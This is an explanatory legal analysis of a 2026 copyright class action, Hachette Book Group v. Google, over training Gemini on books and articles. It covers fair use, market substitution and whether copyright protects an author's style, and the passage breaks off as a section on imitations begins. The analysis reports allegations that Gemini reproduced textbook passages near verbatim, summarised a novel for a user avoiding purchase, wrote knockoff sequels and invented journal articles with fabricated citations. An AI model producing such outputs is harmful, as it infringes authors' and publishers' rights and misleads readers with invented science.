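# Market Substitution and Imitation of Authors' Style in the Publishers' Lawsuit over Google Gemini

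## What are the publishers suing Google for, and what is fair use?

In *Hachette Book Group v. Google*, three publishers and a novelist allege that Google copied millions of books and journal articles without permission to train Gemini, its family of generative AI models, and that Gemini now produces text that readers use in place of those works. They filed the copyright lawsuit on 10 July 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Google's main defence is likely to be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent.

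Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) is the 57-page document that opened the lawsuit, and everything in it is an allegation until a court finds otherwise. Hachette publishes general-interest books under imprints such as Little, Brown and Grand Central. Cengage Learning publishes textbooks. Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *Cell*. The novelist Scott Turow, a former practising lawyer who wrote *Presumed Innocent* and thirteen other bestselling works of fiction, is suing alongside his company S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc., which owns his copyrights. Together, the plaintiffs list 17 sample titles, including Peter Brown's children's novel *The Wild Robot*, a calculus textbook and a review article on drugs for liver cancer.

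The plaintiffs also want to bring a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people in the same position if a judge certifies the group. The proposed class covers anyone who owns the copyright in a book with an ISBN, or a journal article with a DOI or an ISSN, that Google copied without authorisation from its own book services or web scrapes, or while developing and training Gemini. The owner must also have registered the copyright either within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Google copied the work. This requirement excludes the many authors who never registered their copyright.

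The class definition does not depend on what Gemini writes. A novelist whose registered book Google copied belongs to the class even if no user has ever asked Gemini for anything resembling the book.

### Why training involves copying

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Its developer gathers and stores the text, cleans it, loads it into computer memory and splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that record how tokens relate to one another, to improve the predictions.

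Downloading a book, loading it into memory and converting it into tokens each make a copy of it. The plaintiffs add that Google repeats the process for each new version of Gemini. The resulting model is a very large set of numbers, not a library of books, but researchers, including some at Google, have found that models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them on request.

Copyright law applies to training because training involves copying works. The Copyright Act gives an owner several exclusive rights, the first of which is the right to reproduce the work. A developer who makes an unlicensed copy therefore needs a legal defense, even if no one outside the company ever sees it.

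### The four counts

Count I concerns books and articles that Google already held for other reasons. Google Books lets people search inside books and see short snippets, Google Play Books sells ebooks, and Google Scholar indexes academic articles. Publishers supplied files for these services, and the plaintiffs say that nobody gave Google permission to train AI on them. They quote Google's own documents, one of which describes using publishers' books from Google Play as "highly problematic for Google" and puts the potential fines at "$10Bs-$100Bs". They also quote Gemini's lead engineer as saying "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess."

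Count II concerns web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk. In 2021 Google introduced LaMDA, a forerunner of Gemini, which it had trained on 2.97 billion documents. About an eighth of them came from C4, a dataset Google had made by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of scraped pages. According to the complaint, C4 contains text from a site that hosted the pirate collection Z-Library, and its third-largest source is Scribd, a library whose books are available only to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs have a stronger case about the older models than the recent ones because, by their account, Google has closely guarded its training sources since early 2023. For later versions of Gemini, they rely on the little Google has disclosed, such as its 2023 statement that it was scraping the open web to improve Bard (now Gemini) and "future models", and on the inference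 that better models were probably trained on more and better text.

Count III is the copying that takes place in training itself.

Count IV relies on a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act forbids people to remove copyright management information (the copyright notice, the author's name, the publisher's details) when they know or should know that doing so will help or hide infringement. The plaintiffs allege that Google removed this information while preparing its data. Because the rule requires a link to infringement, Count IV would probably be much weaker if a court excused the copying.

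Dividing the copying into three counts matters because the plaintiffs insist that the copies in Counts I and II infringe "regardless of any subsequent use of those copies in model training". If a court accepts that, it could excuse the training and still condemn how Google acquired the books. The division also matters for any argument about competing books. Stored files don't compete with books, but training gives Gemini the ability to write, so harm from Gemini's writing fits most naturally under Count III.

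### Outputs as evidence

No count alleges that Gemini's outputs infringe. All three copyright counts rely only on the right of reproduction, which they apply to the copies Google made while collecting text and training on it. None invokes the separate right over derivative works, meaning works based on an existing one that only the copyright owner may authorise. The plaintiffs do discuss outputs for some fourteen pages of the complaint. They write that Gemini suggests ways to prompt for "additional infringing material", and they call a machine-written sequel to *Presumed Innocent* a plainly unauthorised derivative work.

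The plaintiffs do not explain the choice, but a plausible reason is that a class action needs questions a court can answer for the whole class at once. Whether Google copied the books is much closer to such a question than whether an output infringes, which requires comparing that output with a particular book.

The outputs are evidence of harm, which matters to both fair use and remedies. In deciding fair use, a judge must consider how the copying affects the market for the copied works. As remedies, the plaintiffs want an injunction, for which they plead irreparable injury, the destruction of infringing copies, and money. They can choose to seek either their actual losses plus Google's profits from the infringement, which they would have to prove, or statutory damages. The Copyright Act sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 where the infringement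 was wilful. For a million works, the range would be $750 million to $150 billion, and a court may consider the harm when choosing an amount within it.

### The four fair-use factors

Fair use is a defence, so once the plaintiffs show that Google copied their works, Google must justify the copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for the court to consider. No formula combines them, and a defendant can still win if one or two weigh against it.

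The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask above all whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character rather than serving the same purpose as the original. A reviewer who quotes a novel to criticise it has a new purpose, unlike someone who photocopies it for a friend.

One of the best-known fair use cases involved Google itself. After ten years of litigation over Google Books, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled in 2015 that Google could scan entire books without permission so that the public could search them and see snippets. The purpose of the copying was to help people find books and learn about them, which is not the purpose of the books themselves. The plaintiffs in the Gemini lawsuit argue that the ruling covered only search and snippets, and that it does not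 protect a company that uses the same scans to build an AI system that writes.

The plaintiffs say that training uses the expression in a book "for its intrinsic purpose". They reason that a model learns to write from good writing, which is what the author was selling. By contrast, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), a law professor's submission in the copyright cases against OpenAI before the same New York court, argues that AI training is highly transformative and that commercial motives hardly count against such a use. Both descriptions have some merit. A model extracts patterns from books, which no ordinary reader buys a book to do, and then uses those patterns to produce more prose. Much depends on whether a judge focuses on the extraction or on the resulting prose.

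The second factor is the nature of the copied work. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a table of measurements, because more of the novel is the author's own invention. The proposed class includes owners of largely invented works, such as Turow's thrillers, and of largely factual ones, such as Elsevier's research articles, so this factor may favor some members more than others.

The third factor is the "amount and substantiality of the portion used". Google allegedly copied whole works, which usually counts against a defendant. But the Google Books ruling shows that copying whole works can still be fair use when the purpose requires it. According to the copyright blog Copyhype (2026), the law professor Marketa Trimble thinks this factor has received too little attention in AI training cases.

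The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the copied work, or on the work's value. The word "potential" means that courts consider sales that would be lost if the practice became widespread, as well as sales already lost. The theory that Gemini replaces the books it was trained on depends mainly on this factor. There are two distinct versions of that theory.

Suppose a novelist publishes a mystery about a beekeeper who solves murders. A reader asks a chatbot for the book and receives a long retelling that keeps the characters, follows the plot scene by scene and borrows many of the sentences. The reader is satisfied with the retelling and never buys the novel. This is direct substitution, in which an output takes the place of a particular work because it reproduces or closely tracks that work's expression.

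Market dilution occurs when many chatbot outputs, none of them a copy, compete with human works of the same kind. Suppose the chatbot never produces a line of the novel, but several hundred people use it to write four thousand other beekeeper mysteries, each with its own plot and characters, and sell them for a dollar apiece. Some readers buy one of those, and others scroll through pages of them without finding the original.

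The novelist might lose the same amount of money in both cases, but the legal position is very different. In the first case, an output copied protected parts of the novel, while in the second, the only copying happened when the developer trained the model. Anyone who relies on dilution must therefore persuade a judge that competition from lawful books weighs against fair use for the copying that made those books possible.

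Some lawyers use "indirect substitution" as another name for market dilution, but Sag distinguishes the two. He regards market dilution as a speculative, collective harm that fits badly with individual rights, though he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

### Three alleged harms

The plaintiffs allege three kinds of harm in paragraphs 100 to 133 of the complaint. The first is lost sales, because they say Google took unauthorised copies of books it could have bought. This harm is the simplest and probably the smallest, at least if Google would have bought only one copy of each title. At $20 a copy, a million books would have cost Google $20 million.

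The second is lost licence fees. AI companies now pay for training text, and the plaintiffs point out that Google itself licenses material from the Associated Press, Reddit and Shutterstock. They say Google has deprived them of income from a growing market by taking books without paying. A familiar objection is that this argument is circular. If training is fair use, nobody owes a fee for it, so the missing fee cannot by itself show that training is not fair use. Sag argues similarly that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and adds that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the licensing market already exists and Google is one of its customers.

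The third is substitute outputs, the subject here. The plaintiffs call Gemini "an infinite substitution machine" and describe outputs that include near-verbatim textbook pages, imitations of named authors, and large numbers of new books. They call all of these substitutes, though some would replace the original works directly and others would only dilute the market. Evidence for one kind of harm does not automatically support the other.

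### Does the complaint allege that Google designed Gemini to imitate authors?

The plaintiffs do not quite claim that Google set out to build an imitator of authors, although two phrases in their complaint, read together, suggest it. In paragraph 1 they call Gemini "a purpose-built service designed to generate content that directly substitutes" for their works, a line that the Association of American Publishers, the industry's trade body, repeated in its press release, *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google*. This attributes a purpose to Google, but the purpose is substitution in general, and the line is part of the complaint's opening rhetoric, with no evidence attached. In paragraph 8 they write that Gemini "tailors outputs to mimic the expressive elements and creative choices of specific authors", which describes what Gemini does rather than what Google intended.

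Some of the internal Google documents that the plaintiffs quote show that Google wanted books, especially copyrighted ones, because models trained only on public-domain books did worse on several benchmarks. Others show that staff worried about licences, lawsuits and fines. None shows anyone at Google making the imitation of authors a goal. The plaintiffs' detailed allegations are more modest. They allege that Google knew Gemini could produce substitutes and released it without adequate guardrails.

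The gap may not matter much for the fourth factor, which concerns effects on the market, since an unplanned effect can be as large as a planned one. It could matter more for the first factor, which concerns purpose, because a memo that set out a plan to replace authors would make it much harder for Google to present training as a search for patterns in language. The plaintiffs have not produced such a memo so far, but they may yet find one once they can demand documents from Google in this case.

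### Google's response

The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training* reports that Google had not commented publicly on the filing by the time of the article and did not respond to the news site's requests. Hachette and Cengage had tried in January 2026 to join an older class action against Google in California, and asked to withdraw that request when they sued in New York. In a court filing of 14 July, Google (2026) described the new suit as a "competing putative class action" that raised the same claims, accused the two publishers of "gamesmanship", and asked the California judge to make them pay its legal costs. The Association of American Publishers explains the move differently, saying that some of the publishers' claims fall outside the class proposed in California.

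Google's only written response in July to the substance of the New York suit was that it would address the suit "in due course". It has since asked to move the case to California, and the New York judge, Loretta Preska, heard argument on 8 October without ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026).

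## How does the complaint say Gemini replaces the books it learned from?

The plaintiffs say that Gemini can replace a book in five ways. It can repeat the text almost word for word, summarise it, imitate it, create a derivative work from it, or produce so many new books that the old ones lose their readers. Hachette Book Group's complaint describes at least one example of each. The outputs range from near-verbatim text, which keeps the most of the original, to new books, which keep the least.

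The ranking matters because readers are more likely to accept a close copy in place of the book, and the copy itself is more likely to infringe copyright. NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion Join Class Action Lawsuit Against Google* (2026) quotes Jonathan Woahn of the company cashmere.io, who thinks that plaintiffs in AI cases "struggle to prove" the market harm they need unless a model regurgitates copyrighted text. The publishers put regurgitation first, apparently for this reason.

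### Near-verbatim text

The plaintiffs' best example comes from N. Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*, a market-leading textbook that Cengage publishes. The first prompt asked Gemini for the "brief contents" of "a principles of economics textbook", with the chapters grouped into parts. The prompt didn't name Mankiw or Cengage, but it did include the phrase "principles of economics", which is both the title of his book and a common name for an introductory course. Gemini began to reproduce Mankiw's contents list. In the excerpt the plaintiffs print, all twelve chapter titles match his, in the same order and under the same four part headings.

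The second prompt asked for the section titled "Our First Model: The Circular-Flow Diagram", which explains how households and firms trade with each other. The plaintiffs print about 220 words of Gemini's response. It differs from Mankiw's text in three places: it has "and inventing" where he has "and so on", "the" where he has "a", and one extra subheading. The prompt uses Mankiw's section heading, which a list of chapters would not have contained, so whoever wrote it may well have had the book open. But the heading doesn't include the text of the section, which Gemini had presumably memorised.

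A court would very probably find that this output infringes if the plaintiffs sued over it. Anyone may explain the circular flow of income, but they may not copy Mankiw's sentences to do it. The contents list is a harder case, because a chapter title such as "Externalities" is too short and ordinary for copyright to protect. The plaintiffs therefore stress Mankiw's choice and arrangement of topics, which copyright can protect if they are original enough.

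It is less clear that Gemini has replaced a sale. The plaintiffs point out that a user can get in a few taps what took Mankiw and Cengage years to produce, but they don't describe a student who used Gemini instead of buying the book. A student would have to extract the textbook section by section to replace all of it, and the plaintiffs don't say how much Gemini would reproduce. But a student who needs only one section for the next day's class would not have to extract the rest.

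### Summaries

For the second form, the plaintiffs asked Gemini for an extended summary of Scott Turow's novel *Innocent* "so that I do not have to buy the book". Gemini wrote about 2,000 words on the plot, characters, themes and ending. The printed excerpt describes the main characters, including Rusty Sabich, a judge whom prosecutors accuse of murdering his wife, and follows the novel as it alternates between chapters labelled "Now" and "Then".

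Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs say that a student assigned *Innocent* for class, or a consumer who would otherwise have bought the novel, might read this summary instead. The student is the more believable example. Someone who has to answer questions about a thriller can manage with a good summary, but someone who wants to enjoy it would hardly choose a 2,000-word version that gives away the ending. And students could find summaries long before chatbots existed. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in its own litigation with authors, argues that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online. The publishers could reply that a chatbot will summarise any book on demand, including thousands that nobody has summarised before, though it has probably learned least about those books.

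Few people tell a chatbot that they are trying to avoid buying a book, and the prompt reads as though it was written with a court in mind. Still, the exchange shows that Gemini complied even when the user stated that purpose.

Whether such a summary infringes is a separate question, and a recent ruling gives the plaintiffs some support. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI in the same New York court, held that a jury could find a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel, meaning that it took enough protected expression to infringe. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he reasoned that the summary conveyed the novel's tone and feel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". The publishers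 apparently borrow this wording when they write that the *Innocent* summary "parrots the plot, characters, and themes of the original".

Stein's ruling only partly supports the plaintiffs. He decided only whether the authors' claim could proceed, and he called most of the other outputs before him "significantly less detailed", according to *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. He also took no view on whether the outputs were fair use, according to Law360's *US judge denies OpenAI bid to dismiss authors’ copyright claims* (2025). He distinguished them from summaries of news articles, which he had earlier found not to be substantially similar to the originals. That distinction probably helps Turow, since a news story consists largely of facts that nobody owns, while a novelist invents the plot.

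A summary is weaker evidence that Google copied a book than a near-verbatim passage is, because a model could learn the plot of a famous novel from reviews and fan sites. To strengthen their case, the plaintiffs cite what Gemini said about its source. After Gemini had given details and quotations from N.K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*, they asked where these came from, and it replied that everything came from "internal training data" that included the content of the novel. This is poor evidence, because a chatbot cannot look up its training files to answer such a question and instead generates a plausible reply. The reply is also equivocal, because the reasoning that Gemini displayed alongside it mentions "related analyses" and "the full text or sufficient extracts".

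### Knockoffs

The plaintiffs call an output a knockoff when its plot details, sequence of events, names or other creative choices are close enough to a book's to replace the original for many readers. They give two examples from children's fiction.

One prompt told Gemini to "prepare" Lemony Snicket's *"Who Could That Be at This Hour?"* from the beginning. The first three sentences of the output nearly match the novel's but omit the narrator's admission that he was wrong. After that, Gemini made up its own version, moving the start of the story from the Hemlock Tearoom, near a train, to a "Tea Shop" near a subway station. It kept the names of Snicket's characters, including S. Theodora Markson and Ellington Feint, and his town of Stain'd-by-the-Sea, which has lost its sea and is known for its ink.

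The output takes so many of Snicket's characters and inventions that it could well infringe. But it would not substitute for the novel, because a reader who wanted the novel would soon notice that the output was something else and would still want to read the original.

The other prompt asked only for a children's story "inspired by" Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot*. Within minutes Gemini generated nearly 8,500 words in 20 chapters. When the plaintiffs separately asked Gemini to assess the story, it replied that the story "would likely constitute copyright infringement" if someone published it, and listed the parallels. In both stories, a robot wakes after a crash, accidentally kills a family of geese, finds one surviving egg and raises the gosling. The robot also learns the animals' language by watching them, builds a lodge with a beaver's help and shelters predators and prey together through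 a hard winter.

The chatbot's assessment has very little value as a legal opinion, since it may change if the question is worded differently. The parallels are much more useful because anyone can check them against Brown's book. The plaintiffs print the assessment but none of the story, so readers can't compare its sentences with Brown's.

This example comes closest to showing that an ordinary request can produce a close retelling. But a parent who types that prompt already knows *The Wild Robot* and may own it, so the sale most at risk is probably Brown's next book about the robot.

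### Imitation journal articles

Elsevier's examples in Hachette Book Group's complaint are much less detailed. The plaintiffs say Gemini produces summaries and supposedly complete articles that copy a real paper's organisation and its statements of purpose and method, but invent the data, their source and the technology used to analyse them. Some outputs cite sources that don't exist. The plaintiffs give no prompt, print no output and name no article that Gemini imitated.

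The plaintiffs call these outputs both substitutes for the originals and "junk science". The two claims conflict, because an oncologist who needs the results of a trial gains nothing from invented ones. The plaintiffs answer that most users lack the expertise to spot the errors. That is plausible for the general public, but less plausible for the universities, companies and public bodies that make up most of Elsevier's institutional customers.

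The one lost sale that the plaintiffs spell out is for a different product, the AI tools that some journal publishers have built on their own articles and other licensed material. The plaintiffs say that a user who finds Gemini's answers convincing will not subscribe to such a tool. That may be true, but the tool could also lose customers to any good chatbot, including one that was never trained on Elsevier's articles.

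The infringement case is weak as well. Copyright does not protect a scientific method or a finding, and many papers share the same basic outline. That would change if Gemini copied an author's wording, but nobody can tell without an example. The more natural complaint about a fake paper is that it damages the reputation of the people whose work it imitates, and trademark law may suit that complaint better. News publishers relied partly on trademark law when they sued the AI company Cohere, because its model sometimes invented articles and attached a publisher's name to them. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that the judge allowed those claims to proceed. The publishers suing Google have made no trademark claim.

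### Derivative works

The plaintiffs use a study guide as their example of a derivative work based on a textbook. They asked Gemini for a detailed guide to Chapter 5 of James Stewart's *Calculus: Early Transcendentals*, another Cengage title. Gemini generated a "comprehensive study guide", which it described as "formatted to reflect the structure, notation, and pedagogical emphasis" of the author. The plaintiffs say the guide follows Stewart's choice of material, his section titles and their order, and his methods and examples.

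The plaintiffs claim that a student with a free guide is less likely to buy the textbook or its supplements. The claim is stronger for the supplements, because Cengage sells study aids, solutions manuals and online platforms that compete directly with a free guide. A guide is a poor replacement for the textbook if the instructor sets problems from the book. The plaintiffs also point to Google's "Homework Help" feature, which answers questions from photographs that students upload. A student who photographs a textbook problem already has access to that problem, but may not have paid for it.

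Chapter 5 is about integrals, and nobody owns the rules for finding them. A guide that taught those rules in the usual order would be lawful, but one that reproduced Stewart's particular examples and explanations might infringe. The plaintiffs quote Gemini's description of the guide but include no pages from it, so it is unclear whether the guide would infringe.

The plaintiffs have a stronger claim with fiction, since a sequel needs the author's characters. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that, besides the *Game of Thrones* summary, Stein's ruling quoted ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel to show how an output could be substantially similar to the original. The *Presumed Innocent* sequel in the Google case is nearly 23,000 words, much longer than an outline.

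### A flood of new books

The most general substitutes are books that don't copy any particular author. According to Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs, Gemini can write a 100-page murder mystery, set in a quiet seaside town full of secrets, in 20 minutes for $0.39. At the same rate, a 300-page novel would take an hour and cost $1.17. "No publisher or author can compete with that", they write.

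The plaintiffs are obviously right that Gemini can produce pages cheaply, but generating a manuscript for 39 cents does not mean anyone will read it. They supply neither the prompt nor the mystery itself, so it is impossible to judge whether a reader of crime novels would finish it.

Publishers could lose sales to readers who generate a mystery at home instead of buying one, as well as to sellers whose books might crowd out a novel, as in the beekeeper example. The plaintiffs mix the two in their evidence, quoting the titles of posts by people who used Gemini. One user made a children's storybook "in less than 3 minutes for my kids," while another, who announced "How Gemini co-authored my first ever E Book," may have hoped to sell it. A third shared a 1,700-word prompt for writing a book. The posts show that people make books with Gemini, but not how many copies anyone sold or to whom.

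Other examples are even less closely tied to the claim. The plaintiffs mention an author who published 171 books in seven years and accidentally left an AI prompt in one of them, but they do not say that she used Gemini. Seven years before the complaint was mid-2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so she was probably already writing quickly before chatbots could help her. The plaintiffs also cite a study of self-help titles on Amazon and a Gemini travel guide to a park that Hachette's author has never covered.

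If the plaintiffs sued over the books Gemini generates, they would have no infringement claim as long as the plots, characters and sentences were new. They more or less concede this when they write that such works "go beyond mere copies of specific works". The seaside mystery competes with their books, but a human author who had read many mysteries could lawfully compete in the same way.

### What the lawyers' prompts can prove

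The plaintiffs or people working for them evidently wrote the prompts behind the main examples. Four of those prompts name the work (*Innocent*, the Snicket novel, *The Wild Robot* and Stewart's *Calculus*). The plaintiffs do not say how many attempts each result took, or which version of Gemini produced it. They assert that Gemini "can and does" output substitutes for all 17 of their sample titles, but describe outputs for only seven.

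That may not matter at this stage. In a case against OpenAI, the publisher Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and CNET, alleged that ChatGPT had distributed copies of its articles without their copyright information. OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained such copies. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, rejected the objection. He reasoned that if Ziff Davis could prompt ChatGPT to produce the copies, it was plausible that other people had received them too, and a plaintiff only has to show plausibility at the complaint stage.

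Later the plaintiffs will need evidence of what real users do, and OpenAI has shown how a defendant might respond. In September 2026 it told Stein that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, or seven in ten million, had regurgitated content from the suing authors' books, typically a few dozen words at a time.

The figure comes from OpenAI, which was asking to win its case without a trial, and it concerns a different chatbot and different books. Most conversations have nothing to do with books, so a tiny share of all conversations could still be a large share of those in which people wanted a book. Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in October 2025. If each held ten conversations a month and OpenAI's rate applied, about 4,500 conversations a month would contain regurgitated text. If those passages were only a few dozen words long, as OpenAI's were, they would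 cost publishers almost nothing.

But regurgitation is only the first of the five forms. A search for copied text would miss most of the summary of *Innocent* and all of the seaside mystery. A low rate of regurgitation would therefore badly weaken the publishers' argument about near-verbatim copies but leave their argument about new books largely unaffected.

None of the examples includes a measured lost sale. The plaintiffs predict that a student "may easily forego purchase" or is "less likely to buy". Testing these predictions would require finding out what users did after reading the output, or comparing sales of books that Gemini reproduces well with sales of similar books that it does not reproduce well.

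Google has not yet answered the examples in court. In an August letter to the judge, *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference*, Google's lawyer Nikolaides (2026) argues only about where the case belongs.

### The missing guardrails

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs allege that Google knowingly released Gemini without effective guardrails against any of the five forms of substitution. Guardrails are measures that stop a model from producing certain outputs, such as training it to refuse a request or filtering its answers before the user sees them. The plaintiffs also say that Gemini encourages people who ask for copyrighted works, with replies such as "That's a fantastic idea!"

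The plaintiffs quote Google's published AI principles to show that it knew better. The 2018 version promised to limit harmful or abusive applications, and the current one includes "respecting intellectual property rights" as part of responsible development. A corporate principle does not create a legal duty, but it makes it harder for Google to say that nobody there had thought of the problem. Gemini's compliment to a user for asking about a Snicket novel is weaker evidence. Chatbots praise all sorts of requests, so the compliment probably reflects Gemini's usual tone rather than a policy on piracy.

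The complaint has no separate count for missing guardrails. The allegation supports the claim that Google infringed wilfully, which could raise statutory damages, and it helps to explain why substitutes reach users. It would also fit a claim of contributory infringement, which holds a company responsible for helping its users to infringe. Stein let Ziff Davis bring such a claim against OpenAI in December 2025, reasoning that OpenAI did not have to know of specific infringements. The Supreme Court has since tightened the rules on contributory infringement in a case between the music industry and an internet provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). That may be one reason the publishers, who sued two months after that report, did not bring a contributory claim.

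A filter that compared Gemini's answers with the text of known books should catch 220 words copied from Mankiw. Google could use the scans it already holds of millions of books, although the publishers might object to that use too. A close retelling is harder to detect, but Gemini listed the parallels between its robot story and Brown's novel when asked, so it may be feasible to run an automatic check before such a story reaches the user.

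The plaintiffs fault Google for failing to block "substitutes, substantially similar or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" cover books that copy nothing, such as the seaside mystery. No filter can identify such books by comparing them with existing ones, so to prevent mysteries like this one, Google would have to stop Gemini from writing murder mysteries.

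## Can copyright protect an author's style?

Copyright does not protect an author's style by itself. It protects a novel's sentences, plot and more fully drawn characters, but other writers may adopt the novelist's tone, rhythm and habits of narration. This is a problem for the publishers, because some of the Gemini outputs they complain about copy little more than an author's voice. They need to argue that a lawful imitation can still count against Google.

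### Ideas and expression

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from copyright protection. Copyright protects only expression, meaning the particular form an author gives to ideas.

*Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) traces the rule to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 case about a book on bookkeeping. The Supreme Court refused to let the copyright owner control the bookkeeping method the book described. It compared the method to drawing in perspective. Someone who writes a treatise on perspective has a copyright in the text, but anyone who reads it may draw that way, even if the writer was the first person to do so. To own the technique, the writer would need a patent.

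An inventor who wants a patent must persuade an examiner that the invention is new and not obvious, and the patent lasts 20 years. Copyright arises as soon as an author writes something down, and it lasts until 70 years after the author's death. If copyright covered techniques, and a novelist invented a new way of narrating at 30 and died at 80, the novelist and then the heirs would control it for 120 years.

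Judges who refuse to protect style usually treat it as a technique of this kind. One objection is that style is how an author expresses things, so it should count as expression. Buccafusco thinks both views are right. An author's choices of diction, syntax and pacing are plainly part of what makes a given page original, but a manner general enough to suit any subject is a technique that others should be free to use. He finds the courts about evenly split, though he concedes that opinions of such different weight are hard to count. The split helps novelists less than it sounds, because the best-known rulings protecting style mostly concern illustrations, films and commercials.

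### Where the courts draw the line

*Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1930, is still the leading case for a novelist suing in New York. Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hugely successful play about a Jewish man and an Irish Catholic woman who marry against their fathers' wishes. Universal then released a film about feuding Jewish and Irish families whose children marry. Judge Learned Hand compared the plots and the characters. *Silent Similarity* (Litman, 2015) points out that his opinion never examines Nichols's dialogue, and that the film was silent and told its story almost entirely in images.

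Hand's method was to describe the play in more and more general terms, leaving out more of the details each time. Copyright protects the full script but not a bare statement of what the play is about. Somewhere between the two, expression turns into idea. Hand admitted that nobody had ever fixed that boundary and that nobody could. But he was sure that a quarrel between two families, a marriage and a reconciliation fell on the unprotected side, and Nichols lost.

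Hand applied the same scale to characters, using *Twelfth Night* as his example. If the play were in copyright, a writer who imitated Malvolio closely enough might infringe, but a writer who created a vain steward in love with his mistress would not.

Hand's reasoning also works for style, although he did not apply it that way. Turow's actual sentences belong to him, but a description such as "a narrator who broods on guilt in long, formal sentences full of legal terms" fits many other writers too. The more a description of an author's style leaves out, the more writers it covers and the weaker the case for letting one of them own that style.

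The plaintiffs' most useful precedent on style is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*, a 1987 ruling from the court where they are suing. Saul Steinberg's famous *New Yorker* cover shows a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, with the rest of the world shrunk to a strip behind them. Columbia advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that used the same layout but looked in the opposite direction. Judge Stanton found infringement, giving weight to the pictures' shared "sketchy, whimsical" style because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'".

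The poster copied much more than Steinberg's style, however. Both pictures show a view down across the edge of Manhattan and a river, with about four city blocks seen close up. Both use a band of blue wash for the sky, a red line for the horizon, and the same spiky lettering. The ruling therefore supports counting style when an imitator has also copied the composition of a particular work, but it does not show that Steinberg could have stopped someone from drawing an unrelated scene in his style.

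Later rulings from the same court are less favourable to artists who claim a style. In *Dean v. Cameron* (2014), the illustrator Roger Dean argued that the film *Avatar* had borrowed from his fantasy landscapes. The judge held that a court must compare the film with each of Dean's pictures separately, and may not combine an artist's works into one work with a common style. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), a painter said that Starbucks had taken the "core" of her art, which consisted of overlapping coloured rays. The judge saw no difference between this "core" and an unprotected style.

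These rulings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to own a literary voice. Readers recognise a voice because it recurs across several books, but each book has its own copyright, and an infringement claim has to be based on a particular book.

The few rulings on prose also hold that copyright does not protect style. Litwak (2004) describes a lawsuit by a playwright whose play brought Marilyn Monroe back from the dead to look over her life. The court quickly dismissed the stylistic similarities because "a particular writing style or method of expression standing alone is not protected". In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a group of authors objected that Meta's language model, Llama, could mimic their writing on request. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is".

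Buccafusco proposes treating each work as a union of style and subject, so that only someone who takes both infringes. In his example, a painter named Leo asks an AI system to depict his Oregon hometown in the style of an established artist, Frida, who has never painted it. Leo would not infringe, because he has taken Frida's style but none of her subjects, and the same would be true if he had painted the picture by hand. The proposal is not yet law, but it fits *Steinberg*, where the poster took the view as well as the drawing style, and the cases in which artists claimed a style alone and lost.

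### Characters and sequels

A sequel with an entirely new plot can still infringe copyright because it reuses the original's characters. *Anderson v. Stallone*, a 1989 ruling from a federal court in California, is the standard example. After seeing *Rocky III*, the writer Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page treatment for a fourth film. He later sued Sylvester Stallone and the studio, alleging that *Rocky IV* had used his story. The court held that copyright protected Rocky and the other main characters, and that Anderson's treatment was an unauthorised derivative work. Anderson therefore had no copyright even in the parts he had invented, so his infringement claim failed.

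The closest New York case involved J.D. Salinger. In 2009 the Swedish writer Fredrik Colting published a novel about a 76-year-old "Mr. C", who is recognisably Holden Caulfield from *The Catcher in the Rye*. Salinger sued, and the trial judge barred publication in the United States after finding that Colting had probably infringed. A year later the Second Circuit set the ban aside because the judge had used the wrong test for granting it, but agreed that Salinger was likely to win on infringement.

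Voice mattered a little in that dispute. The courts noted that both narrators are sarcastic, use slang and digress constantly. As in *Steinberg*, the shared style strengthened a claim that already had a stronger basis, in this case a character.

### The three imitations in the complaint

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs describe three imitations of named or identifiable authors that test the line between style and expression.

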